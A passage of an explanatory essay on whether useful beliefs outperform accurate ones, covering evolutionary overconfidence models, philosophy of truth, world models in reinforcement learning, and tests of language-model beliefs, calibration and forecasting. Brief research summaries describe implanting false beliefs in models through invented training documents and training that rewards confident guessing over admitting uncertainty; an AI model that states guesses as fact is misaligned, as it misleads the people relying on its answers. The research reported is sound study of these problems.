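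- The individual is really stronger, but the rival underrates it and fights. The individual wins and gains r − c.
- The individual is really stronger, and the rival overrates it and gives way. The individual gains r.
- The individual is really weaker, and the rival claims the resource whether it overrates or underrates the individual. The individual loses c in both of these cases.

The average payoff from making a claim is (r − c)/4 + r/4 − c/2 = r/2 − 3c/4, which is positive when r is more than 1.5 times c. The overconfident individual makes the claim because it wrongly feels sure that it is stronger. But an individual that accurately put its chance of being stronger at about 1/2 would also make the claim if it worked out the average payoff. The model's "unbiased" individuals lose because they claim only when they think they are stronger, however valuable the resource is. The truth strategy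 in Hoffman's theorem also loses because it acts only on its best guess.

Johnson and Fowler acknowledge in their supplement that overconfident individuals behave as if they had calculated expected payoffs. They suggest that selection may have favoured overconfidence because being overconfident is simpler than doing the calculation. The model therefore does not show that overconfidence beats accurate credences combined with good decisions.

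In *Evolution*, a commentary on the model, van Veelen and Nowak (2011) stress that overconfidence is an advantage only if the rewards outweigh the risks. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) find this kind of explanation incomplete and say that a good theory may need to explain the evolution of the mechanisms behind behaviour and the constraints they impose. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (2016) adds bluffing to the competition, describes it as a clear but risky advantage, and warns that overconfidence can harm the overconfident individual.

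### Positive illusions

McKay and Dennett's 2009 survey, *The Evolution of Misbelief*, starts from the presumption that true beliefs are adaptive and looks for exceptions. To qualify, a false belief must be useful systematically, not through luck, and useful in itself, not as a by-product of something else. It must also be a real belief rather than a cautious way of acting, which excludes much of error management. McKay and Dennett accept only one of the candidates they examine, *positive illusions*, in which people overrate their own qualities, their control over events or their prospects. The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown had argued in 1988 that such illusions are normal and good for mental health.

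People tend to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits, especially traits they can control. Mark Alicke found this in a 1985 experiment, and Ignazio Ziano and colleagues found it again in 2021 when they repeated the experiment with more than 1,500 participants.

But someone who claims to be better than average may be right. Suppose 90 people in 100 have a 1% risk of an illness and the other 10 have a 31% risk. The average risk is 4%, so 90 people can correctly say that their risk is below average. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that statistical effects could produce much of the apparent evidence for unrealistic optimism.

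Showing that the illusions are beneficial is harder still. Happiness may make people think well of themselves, and people who exaggerate their abilities may also exaggerate how happy they are. In 2019 Sarah Humberg and colleagues compared people's ratings of their own reasoning and vocabulary with their test scores, using five studies with nearly 3,000 participants in total. On most measures of psychological adjustment, people with higher opinions of themselves did better, whatever their scores. The results generally counted against both the idea that accurate self-knowledge is best and the idea that slight exaggeration is best.

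If a high opinion of oneself is what helps, an able person can benefit without any error, but a less able person can benefit only by holding a false belief, which is the kind of case McKay and Dennett need. However, these results show only that high self-ratings and good adjustment are correlated, not that one causes the other.

Confidence might also help people succeed by making them try harder. Suppose a climber's chance of clearing a gap is 0.42 + 0.3x, where x is her credence that she will clear it. A credence of 0.6 is accurate, since it makes her chance 0.6. A credence of 0.9 is too high, but it raises her chance to 0.69. If she has to jump to get off the mountain, she is better off with the false belief.

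But suppose there is also a safe path, and falling would be four times as bad for her as clearing the gap would be good. Jumping is then worthwhile only if her chance is above 0.8. With a credence of 0.6 she would sensibly take the path, but at 0.9 she would jump and probably regret it. She would do best to judge the risk accurately while deciding and become overconfident only after committing to the jump, but few people can change their beliefs at will.

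### Beliefs that influence other people

The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Someone who believes his own boasts won't show the signs that can give a knowing liar away. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this idea in an experiment published in 2019. Participants took an intelligence test, and some then learned that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. These participants became more confident about their results, and greater confidence made people more persuasive.

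Self-deception has a disadvantage that lying does not, because the self-deceiver acts on the false belief in private too. A man who convinces himself that his unsafe car is safe may sell it for more, but until it sells he will also drive his children in it.

Dynomight's blog post *Effectiveness beats accuracy* gives the example of two people who share a home. Each will probably think they do more of the washing-up than the other gives them credit for, perhaps because this makes them more convincing negotiators. A simpler explanation is that people see all of their own washing-up and only some of anyone else's.

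A shared belief can also help a group, whether or not it is true. Dynomight imagines friends starting a business in which theft would be easy. If they all believe that an omnipotent power rewards good behaviour after death, and their community punishes betrayal severely, they can trust each other without spending money on monitoring.

Beliefs can also signal loyalty to a group, though a belief that everyone shares doesn't distinguish members from outsiders. Someone who professes an implausible doctrine risks being laughed at by outsiders, which gives other members a reason to trust that person's commitment. But people can profess a doctrine without believing it, so, as with boasting, real belief adds something only if others can detect insincerity.

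The popularity of a false belief is not good evidence that it benefits the people who hold it. In the model by Efferson and colleagues, people who learn by watching each other can all settle on the same mistake, even if they interpret their evidence correctly. This happens when neither the consequences of errors nor a cognitive bias pushes them towards one choice.

### Stich on the value of truth

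If false beliefs sometimes serve us better than true ones, it is unclear why we should value truth for its own sake. The philosopher Stephen Stich raised this problem in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). He treats a belief as a brain state, which is true or false only under some interpretation that links brain states to conditions in the world. Our usual interpretation is one of many. Another would link the same brain states to different conditions, and Stich calls beliefs that meet those conditions "true*". He sees no good reason to prefer true beliefs to true* ones unless true beliefs are more useful.

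A false belief is sometimes more useful than a true one. In Stich's example, a man correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it and dies when it crashes. If he had believed it left at 8:45, he would have missed it and lived. Stich concludes that we should judge ways of thinking by how well they help us achieve whatever we value.

One reply is that the false belief about the flight would have been useful only by luck. A traveller who always believed flights left an hour later than they did would miss nearly all of them, and he would need accurate information to miss only the doomed one. Stich can accept this, because the reply gives only a practical reason to prefer truth.

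The philosopher Hilary Kornblith replied more generally that anyone who has aims has a reason to care about truth, even if they accept Stich's standard. To find out which ways of thinking serve our aims, we have to predict their effects accurately. Particular beliefs may still be more useful when false, but we would need true beliefs to identify them.

### Plantinga's argument

Alvin Plantinga used the difference between useful and true beliefs to argue against *naturalism*, the view that there is no God or anything like God. Natural selection affects beliefs only through the behaviour they cause. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who survives by running away from a tiger. Paul may run because he wants to live and believes that the tiger is dangerous, or because he wants to pet the tiger and believes that running away is the best way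 to do it.

Plantinga concludes that if naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our minds are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate. Someone who accepts both therefore has a reason to doubt all their beliefs, including naturalism. He does not make the same objection to evolution guided by God, who could have ensured that it produced reliable minds.

To show how low the probability could be, suppose each of 100 independent beliefs has an even chance of being true. The chance that at least 75 are true is less than one in a million. But beliefs are not independent, because people use the same ones for many purposes. If Paul thinks that running away is how to pet an animal, he will also run away from friendly dogs and never pet one. His mistake about tigers helps only because he also has a strange desire to pet them, and he would need another lucky combination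 for every other danger.

Plantinga has a better example, in which a tribe thinks everything is a witch. When its members see a tall tree, they think "that witch is tall". All such beliefs are false, yet they guide action well. Members of the tribe can tell tall trees from short ones and predict as well as anyone which tree will fall in a storm. Their beliefs preserve the structure of the world and would score well on any test of prediction, so the example does little to support the idea that selection favours inaccurate predictions.

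Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober objected in 1998 that we know much more than that naturalism and evolution are true. A particular hand of cards is very improbable given only that someone shuffled the pack, but a player who can see the hand need not doubt it. Plantinga would answer that we have to assess any further evidence with our minds, whose reliability is in question. But every way of checking a mind uses a mind, so a believer in God would find this doubt just as hard to remove.

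Natural selection gives us more reason to expect accurate beliefs about some subjects than about others. People who were often wrong about rivers and snakes would have left fewer descendants. Being wrong about one's own charm, or believing that everything is a witch, might have made no difference or even helped.

### The fox and the rabbit

The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that minds work better when they keep predictions separate from wishes. In its example, Aesop's fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, then later meets a rabbit who can jump high enough to fetch them for a small payment.

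Suppose the grapes are worth 10 to the fox if they are sweet and nothing if they are sour, and his evidence supports a credence of 0.8 that they are sweet. He learned nothing about their taste from his failed jump. If the rabbit charges 1, the fox can expect to gain 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 by accepting. But if disappointment has lowered his credence to 0.05, he expects to lose 0.5 and refuses. The companion points out that the fox has been inefficient either way, because he should have paid the rabbit if he wanted the grapes and should not have wasted energy jumping if he did not.

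A defender of useful falsehoods could reply that the belief comforts the fox. If the comfort is worth 2 to him, the belief does him more good than harm as long as the probability of meeting such a rabbit is below 2/7. To check this, the fox would have to consider how likely he is to get another chance, but he has no reason to do so once he is sure the grapes are sour. He also has no reason to taste a fallen grape, although by Good's theorem an agent that updates properly cannot expect to lose by taking a free look. His mistake is therefore likely to last, and he will refuse the next rabbit too.

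## What AI agents trained for reward have to know

The dispute over useful and accurate representations is also a practical question in AI. Engineers who want an agent to earn rewards have to decide whether to teach it an accurate model of its surroundings or only what it needs to choose well.

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks defended the second approach in "Intelligence without representation". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, summarise his view as holding that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from agents that sense and act in a continual loop, without learning explicit representations. Brooks's mobile robots worked in layers. One steered the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and neither used a map.

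A robot like this doesn't have to remember where a wall is, because it can sense the wall when it gets there. Sensing helps less with things that are out of sight or haven't happened yet. For example, a robot at the top of a staircase can't sense what would happen if it drove on.

Many later AI systems followed Brooks in being *model-free*. They learn which actions bring reward in which situations, without an explicit *world model*, an internal model that predicts how actions change the environment. Richens and colleagues say that the success of model-free agents across many tasks has largely supported Brooks's view. They also cite growing evidence that such agents learn world models implicitly.

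### Better predictions, worse plans

A *model-based* agent learns a world model and uses it to compare actions before taking one. Designers usually train the model to predict as accurately as possible, and separately train the agent to earn as much reward as possible. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named the gap between these two aims "objective mismatch". It argued that a model that predicts more accurately does not necessarily give better control, and examined the effects in simulated control tasks. A later survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reported that a model's accuracy was often uncorrelated with the quality of the agent's actions.

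Suppose a robot has to get a parcel across a river. Going to the ferry earns a reward of 10 if the ferry is running and 0 if it isn't, while going by road always earns 6. The ferry runs on 70% of days, so going to the ferry earns 7 on average and the robot should choose it. The robot could use either of two models. Both predict whether the ferry is running, and both also predict ten features of the river that have nothing to do with the ferry, such as ducks by the dock. Each feature is present on 90% of days.

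| Model | Chance given to each river feature (truth 0.9) | Chance given to the ferry running (truth 0.7) | Average Brier penalty | Robot's choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.103 | Road | 6 |
| Sparse | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.252 | Ferry | 7 |

The sparse model is less accurate than the detailed model on all eleven questions, including the only one that affects the robot's plan, which is whether the ferry is running. The robot should take the ferry whenever the chance that it is running is above 0.6. The sparse model still produces the better plan because its estimate is on the correct side of 0.6, while the detailed model's estimate is closer to the true chance but on the wrong side.

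This advantage depends on facing the same decision every day. Suppose instead that the payoff for going by road is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 each day. A robot with the detailed model then loses 0.11 a day on average compared with a robot that knows the ferry's true chances, and one with the sparse model loses 0.31. The average loss is five times the square of the model's error about the ferry. We would expect this result from Schervish's theorem, because the varying payoff tests each estimate at every threshold.

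Planning can also magnify a model's errors, because an agent that compares many actions is likely to choose one whose results its model overrates. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) tried to fix the mismatch by training the model and the agent for a single objective, so that an improvement in either would raise a guaranteed minimum on expected reward. A third component learns to tell real events from predicted ones. The model learns to make its predictions look real, and the agent learns to avoid situations where they don't. A system loosely based on this method performed about as well as earlier model-based systems, and better on some tasks that required difficult exploration.

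According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), the mismatch is often tolerable when an agent has a single task, because the model can specialise in the situations the agent meets. The mismatch becomes critical when the environment changes.

### Predicting only rewards and values

If a robot's payoffs don't depend on ducks, its designers could leave ducks out of its model. MuZero, a system that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2019, extended this idea. It learned chess, Go, the Japanese game shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given their rules. For each possible move it evaluates, its model predicts the immediate reward, the total reward likely to follow, and which moves look promising next. Its designers did not train it to predict the board or the screen, so its internal states need not resemble either.

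In 2020 the computer scientist Christopher Grimm and his colleagues formalized such models using the idea of *value equivalence*. An agent can judge an action by adding the action's immediate reward to the expected value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and ways of valuing states, if this calculation gives the same results with both. In the ferry example, a value-equivalent model must give the ferry a 0.7 chance of running, but it can give any chance to the ducks.

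Grimm and his colleagues also proved that the more policies and ways of valuing states the set includes, the fewer models are value equivalent to the true one. With enough of them, only a perfect model of the environment qualifies. For example, if the robot later has to photograph ducks, its model has to predict the ducks correctly too.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines "world model" broadly enough to cover both approaches, as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or changes that helps an agent understand, predict or decide. The representation need only capture what is relevant to its purpose. Zhu also describes recent "world-action models", which learn to predict the world and to choose actions together.

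### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues define a world model more strictly, as an approximation of the environment's *transition probabilities* with a known limit on its error. Transition probabilities are the chances that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent can't be broadly capable without having learned these probabilities.

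Their agents pursue goals made up of sub-goals to be achieved in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, the robot should look for the engineer. An observer who knows that the robot usually chooses well can therefore learn something about the machine from the robot's choice.

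The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If its *failure rate* is δ, its chance of achieving any goal up to a certain depth is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. An agent with a failure rate of 10% must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that an ideal agent would achieve 80% of the time.

Suppose we want to learn from such an agent's behavior how often the ferry runs. We give it a goal that requires ten trips to the dock and can be met in either of two ways: the agent presses a red button first and the ferry then runs on at most k of the ten trips, or it presses a green button first and the ferry runs on more than k. The agent can't affect the ferry, so the best it can do is press the button for the more likely outcome.

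We then repeat the question with different values of k. If the ferry runs 70% of the time, the chance that it runs on at most six of the ten trips is 0.35, so the agent should press green when k is 6. The chance that it runs on at most seven is 0.62, so the agent should press red when k is 7. An agent with a failure rate of 10% has to make the same two choices, because the wrong button would reduce its chance of success by far more than a tenth. The agent switches from green to red at 7 out of 10, so we can estimate the probability as 0.7 without looking inside the agent.

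The procedure is like offering someone a series of bets at different odds. We could find Alice's credence in rain in Levinstein's example the same way, by watching her decide whether to take an umbrella at many different thresholds. We could infer only her beliefs from her choices, but we can learn about the world from the agent's choices because Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds.

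### How accurate the model has to be

Let p be the true transition probability and p̂ the estimate. If the agent's failure rate is at most δ for all goals up to depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Testing a transition N times requires a goal of depth 2N + 1, with one sub-goal for the first button and two for each trial. Suppose p is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10%. At depth 51, which allows 25 trials, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. At depth 201, which allows four times as many trials (100), the limit halves to √(0.5/180), or about 0.053.

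The formula has to hold for every failure rate and probability, so it can be much too conservative in a particular case. In this example, the agent's permitted choices limit the estimate to 0.48 or 0.52 with 25 trials and to 0.5 with 100.

Even a poor agent must have learned a lot if it can pursue long enough goals. With a failure rate of 90%, the limit of 0.105 still applies at depth 451. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. Designers can leave out an explicit model, but any agent that reaches this standard will have learned the same information.

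The conclusion is stronger than that of Leonard Savage's representation theorem, which shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain standards of consistency acts *as if* it had particular beliefs, which may be false. It is also stronger than Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 "good regulator" theorem, which people often quote as showing that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in that theorem could be a rule to take the same action in every state.

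### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and the experimenters trained ten agents for each amount of experience. They then questioned the agents using goals of different depths and compared the estimated probabilities with the true ones. These were the average errors:

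| Steps of experience | Maximum depth 10 | Maximum depth 50 | Maximum depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The procedure recovered more accurate models from agents with more experience, which could handle deeper goals. Asking about goals deeper than 50 made little difference, probably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. Ten thousand random steps allow only about 100 tries of each action in each state.

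The procedure worked even though the agents did not meet the theorem's conditions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula gave no useful limit on the error. A low average failure rate was enough in practice.

The experiment is weaker evidence about model-free agents, because every agent in it learned an explicit model and used it to choose its actions. The results show that an outsider can recover such a model from behaviour alone, but not that a model-free agent would develop one.

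### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe fully and whose probabilities never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible events such as breaking a vase. Few real environments are like this. Richens and colleagues expect the demands on an agent to be greater in more realistic settings, but their proof does not cover those settings.

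It also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It would choose the left lever if the left worked 90% of the time and the right 20%, and also if they worked 50% and 40% of the time. Even if the agent is perfect, its choices don't limit what the probabilities could be. The tick's single decision to let go of its plant is similar.

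An agent can also have a model that is accurate by most measures but wrong about a rare disaster. Suppose an accident follows an action one time in 200. With a failure rate of 10% and a depth of 201, the formula allows an error of about 0.0074, which is larger than the probability of the accident. Betting questions about the number of accidents in 100 trials would not reveal whether the agent knew of the danger. The chance of no accidents is about 0.61, so a perfect agent would bet on none, and so would an agent that thought accidents were impossible. The depth would have to be about 44,000 for the formula to guarantee an error of no more than a tenth of the probability.

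The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a model, but Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. A giant table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, since an observer could recover the probabilities from it. Someone who doesn't consider such a table intelligent can therefore still deny that every agent covered by the theorem has beliefs.

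A sceptic might add that the proof uses peculiar goals, such as having a ferry run on at most seven days out of ten. Few people want such things, and doing well at these goals mostly requires knowing the odds. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a few of these goals and that other sets of simple tasks would probably work too. This seems plausible, because many ordinary choices between plans also depend on which is more likely to succeed. But an agent could be useful at a wide range of tasks without facing enough such choices to reveal every probability.

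Adapting to new environments requires even more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Suppose fog and ferry cancellations usually occur together. An agent pursuing goals in that environment may need to know only how often each combination occurs. But if the ferry company installs radar, the agent needs to know whether fog was causing the cancellations.

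### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that an agent always does the same thing in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. For these agents, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the red and green buttons would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices would reveal nothing.

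With N trials, the error for these agents is at most

√( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the limit is about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.08 at depth 201. Both are larger than the limits for deterministic agents, but agents that choose at random still have to learn about their environment.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. We could offer the agent a choice between the ferry running several times in a row and a single failure to run. If the ferry runs 70% of the time, the chance of three runs in a row is 34%, the chance of four is 24%, and the chance of one failure is 30%. A perfect agent will prefer three runs to one failure, but one failure to four runs. From those two choices alone, an observer can work out that the ferry's chance of running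 is between about 68% and 72%.

The theorem also holds when the agent can't observe everything, but only if its goals refer to the real states of the world. The agent may then achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, the theorem fails. In a world where every state looked the same, an agent could do perfectly on such goals while knowing nothing about the differences between states. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if agents lost reward for taking too long, because the proof assumes they can wander at random until they reach the right state.

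This fits Dalla Riva's theorem about many tasks, but that theorem is about which states an agent tells apart, while these results are about what it knows about the effects of its actions.

### Learning orbits without learning gravity

The theorems describe what an agent must know if it succeeds at enough goals. Researchers have also tested whether real networks learn the structure behind their training data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' motions very accurately by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applied to problems unrelated to orbits.

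Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets. It had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

They then tested what the network had learned by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions of the rest were poor.

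In a larger version of this test, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One depended on a single mass and did not include distance. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, velocities and positions, the program recovered Newton's law from that model's answers every time, so the method could find the law.

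The network is a difficult case for anyone who measures intelligence by predictive accuracy, because it understands orbits extremely well when judged by the positions of planets but very little when judged by forces. As with the table of sums, the verdict depends on how far the test questions go beyond familiar ones. The result doesn't conflict with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because the network had only one task and did not pursue goals.

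### Enough of the board

Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they trained five kinds of network on lists of moves from 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing tiles. The networks were never shown a board, but their top predictions were legal moves about 90% of the time.

To test whether the networks relied on the board, Vafa and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned them on small sets of made-up answers that depended only on the board position. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games in the same position, and usually different answers for games in different positions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for matching answers when positions matched and 0.62 for differing answers when they differed. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had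 not helped. After training, the other four kinds of network improved on the first score and got worse on the second.

When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The networks also tended to treat different positions alike if the legal moves were the same. They seemed to have learned as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

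This comes close to ecological veridicality for a single task. As expected, it was a disadvantage when the tasks changed. When Vafa and colleagues set new tasks that depended on the board, such as identifying which player had more tiles, networks that had scored better on the earlier tests generally did better.

### Kepler's network and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit network had failed partly because of how Vafa and colleagues had encoded its data. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own label. At the start of training, the labels for two neighbouring intervals were no more alike than any other two. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud of points. Because the network couldn't measure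 distances reliably, it had little chance of discovering a law about distance.

Liu and colleagues gave a new network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added small random errors to the training positions so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes. With these changes, it predicted orbits better than the best network that used labels, whatever the amount of training data.

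The network still did not work the way Newton's theory does. Liu and colleagues tested which quantities they could recover from its internal activity with a linear formula. When the network had access to 100 past positions, they could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it had access to only the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

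The difference makes sense because a network with a long record can fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue the curve, but two positions show only where the planet is and how fast it is moving. A network given only those has to calculate how gravity will change that motion.

The network with the long record also predicted orbits better, because fitting a whole ellipse reduces the effect of small errors. So the network that came closest to Newton's law made less accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient.

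Planets do move in ellipses, or nearly so, and Newton showed that this follows from his law, so it is a little unfair to call the ellipse a shortcut. Both networks preserve real structure, but they differ in which further questions that structure could help answer. An ellipse fitted to past positions would be no use if another star passed by and pulled the planet off course, whereas a law of force could still apply. Liu and colleagues expect Newton's kind of model to work much better in unfamiliar cases, but they present this as speculation.

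The reply by Liu and colleagues also uses a different kind of test. Vafa and colleagues had argued that many quantities may be readable from a network's internal activity, and that reading them does not show which ones the network uses. Liu and colleagues showed that the force is present in the two-position network, in a simpler setting with one planet and a fixed sun, but they did not fine-tune the network on a few known forces to see whether it would apply Newton's law to the rest.

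## Whether today's AI systems count as intelligent

The networks that predicted orbits and Othello moves each had one narrow task, so researchers could ask exactly what they had learned. Commercial AI systems are harder to judge because they do many things, some better than others. AI systems also differ in kind. Stockfish only chooses chess moves. A language model without tools answers from what it learned in training and can't search, open files or run programs. An *agent* puts a language model in a loop with such tools. Software carries out the model's instructions and returns the results, repeating this until the model signals that it has finished.

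Stockfish is the easiest to assess, because it has something close to credences about chess. Since 2022 its developers have scaled its evaluations so that a score of 1.00 means a 50% chance of winning a game against itself, and anyone can check these scores against results. But even very strong engines can be incoherent. In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr found that another engine, Leela Chess Zero, sometimes gave opposing evaluations to positions that are equivalent under the rules, such as mirror images. Training presumably didn't remove these errors because they lose too few games.

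### Do language models have beliefs?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). These probabilities are credences about text, which can differ from credences about the world. If a model is given the opening of a pamphlet claiming that the moon landings were faked, it should assign a high probability to more false claims, because that is how such pamphlets continue. The model can therefore predict text accurately while producing falsehoods.

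The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a bare language model has no beliefs in the full sense, because it only predicts which words are likely to follow and can't check them against the world. He thought it would become more apt to speak of belief as models gained senses and tools. Followers of Dennett set a lower standard, under which a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer is the best way to predict what it does. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann proposed in 2024 that a model's internal state is more like a belief the more it tracks the truth on matters the model should know about, fits with the model's other states, works the same way across subjects, and affects the model's answers.

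Early attempts to find such states went badly. In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann retested two methods that use a model's internal activity to determine whether it represents a sentence as true. The methods often failed when the sentences contained "not", so they had probably detected something other than truth.

Later evidence is more favourable. *Inside-Out* (2025), by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, compared what three models said with what a simple program could read from their internal activity. The internal activity separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' outward behaviour did, by an average of 40% in relative terms. In extreme cases, the program could clearly pick out the right answer from the internal activity, yet the model did not produce it once in 1,000 attempts. Grading only the answers would underrate such a model's knowledge.

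In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues tried to give models new beliefs by training them on many invented documents that took a false claim for granted. They tested whether the models applied the claim to questions several logical steps away, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally as they represented true claims. The models often did all three. But claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile, and the models represented them differently from true claims. We would expect this if the models hold many connected beliefs, since a false claim is harder to maintain when it conflicts with many other beliefs.

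Testing a model's forecasts for consistency doesn't require access to its internals. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. If it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 when a party wins, someone could sell it a ticket on each party for a total of $1.20. At most one ticket would pay out, so the model would lose at least 20 cents. Paleka and colleagues presented a study in 2025 that used such guaranteed losses to measure how inconsistent AI forecasters were. The more consistent forecasters also tended to get better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

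Together these results make it reasonable to say that language models have some beliefs, at least on Levinstein and Herrmann's graded standard. Someone who follows Shanahan can accept all the results and still reserve the word "belief" for systems that check what they say. The accuracy view can largely avoid this dispute, because it covers predictions as well as beliefs, and an examiner can score a prediction without deciding whether the model believes it.

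### Calibration and factual errors

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the things it considers 70% likely turn out to be true. Calibration is only part of accuracy. On the Watchers' planet, where it rains on 30 days in 100, a Watcher who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated but has an average Brier penalty of 0.21. A Watcher who looks for the ring around the moon is equally well calibrated but has an average penalty of only 0.14.

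OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on exam questions after learning to predict text. The further training that turned it into a chatbot made its calibration much worse.

Adam Kalai and colleagues offered a partial explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. They compared two OpenAI models on a set of short factual questions:

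| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

If only right answers count, o4-mini scores higher. But it was right on only about a quarter of the questions it answered, while the other model was right on almost half of those it answered. Kalai and colleagues suggest subtracting points for errors. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right answer earns one, a model should answer only when its credence in the answer is above 3/4.

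This is a real case of training that rewards a false show of confidence. But the training may not have distorted the model's internal credences. A model could have a sensible credence of 0.3 in an answer and still state it as fact because the test gives no credit for hesitation.

Both models are now well over a year old, and newer ones can often look up the answer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In a test that involves finding figures in real spreadsheets and reports, it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average accuracy on a single attempt is therefore between 62.5% and about 91%, depending on how evenly its errors are spread over the questions.

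### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is a good test of accuracy because nobody can memorise the answer to a question about the future. Between January and April 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament in which AI forecasters ("bots") and ten professional human forecasters answered the same 99 questions. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts and compared the two using the logarithmic score, multiplied by 100.

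The bots averaged −1.25 against the professionals (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −1.25 means about 1% less. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot, though Metaculus considers the team comparison more reliable.

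The seasonal Metaculus Cup is open to a much wider field. In the spring, humans took the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI won for the first time in the summer cup, which ended on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot alone, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars.

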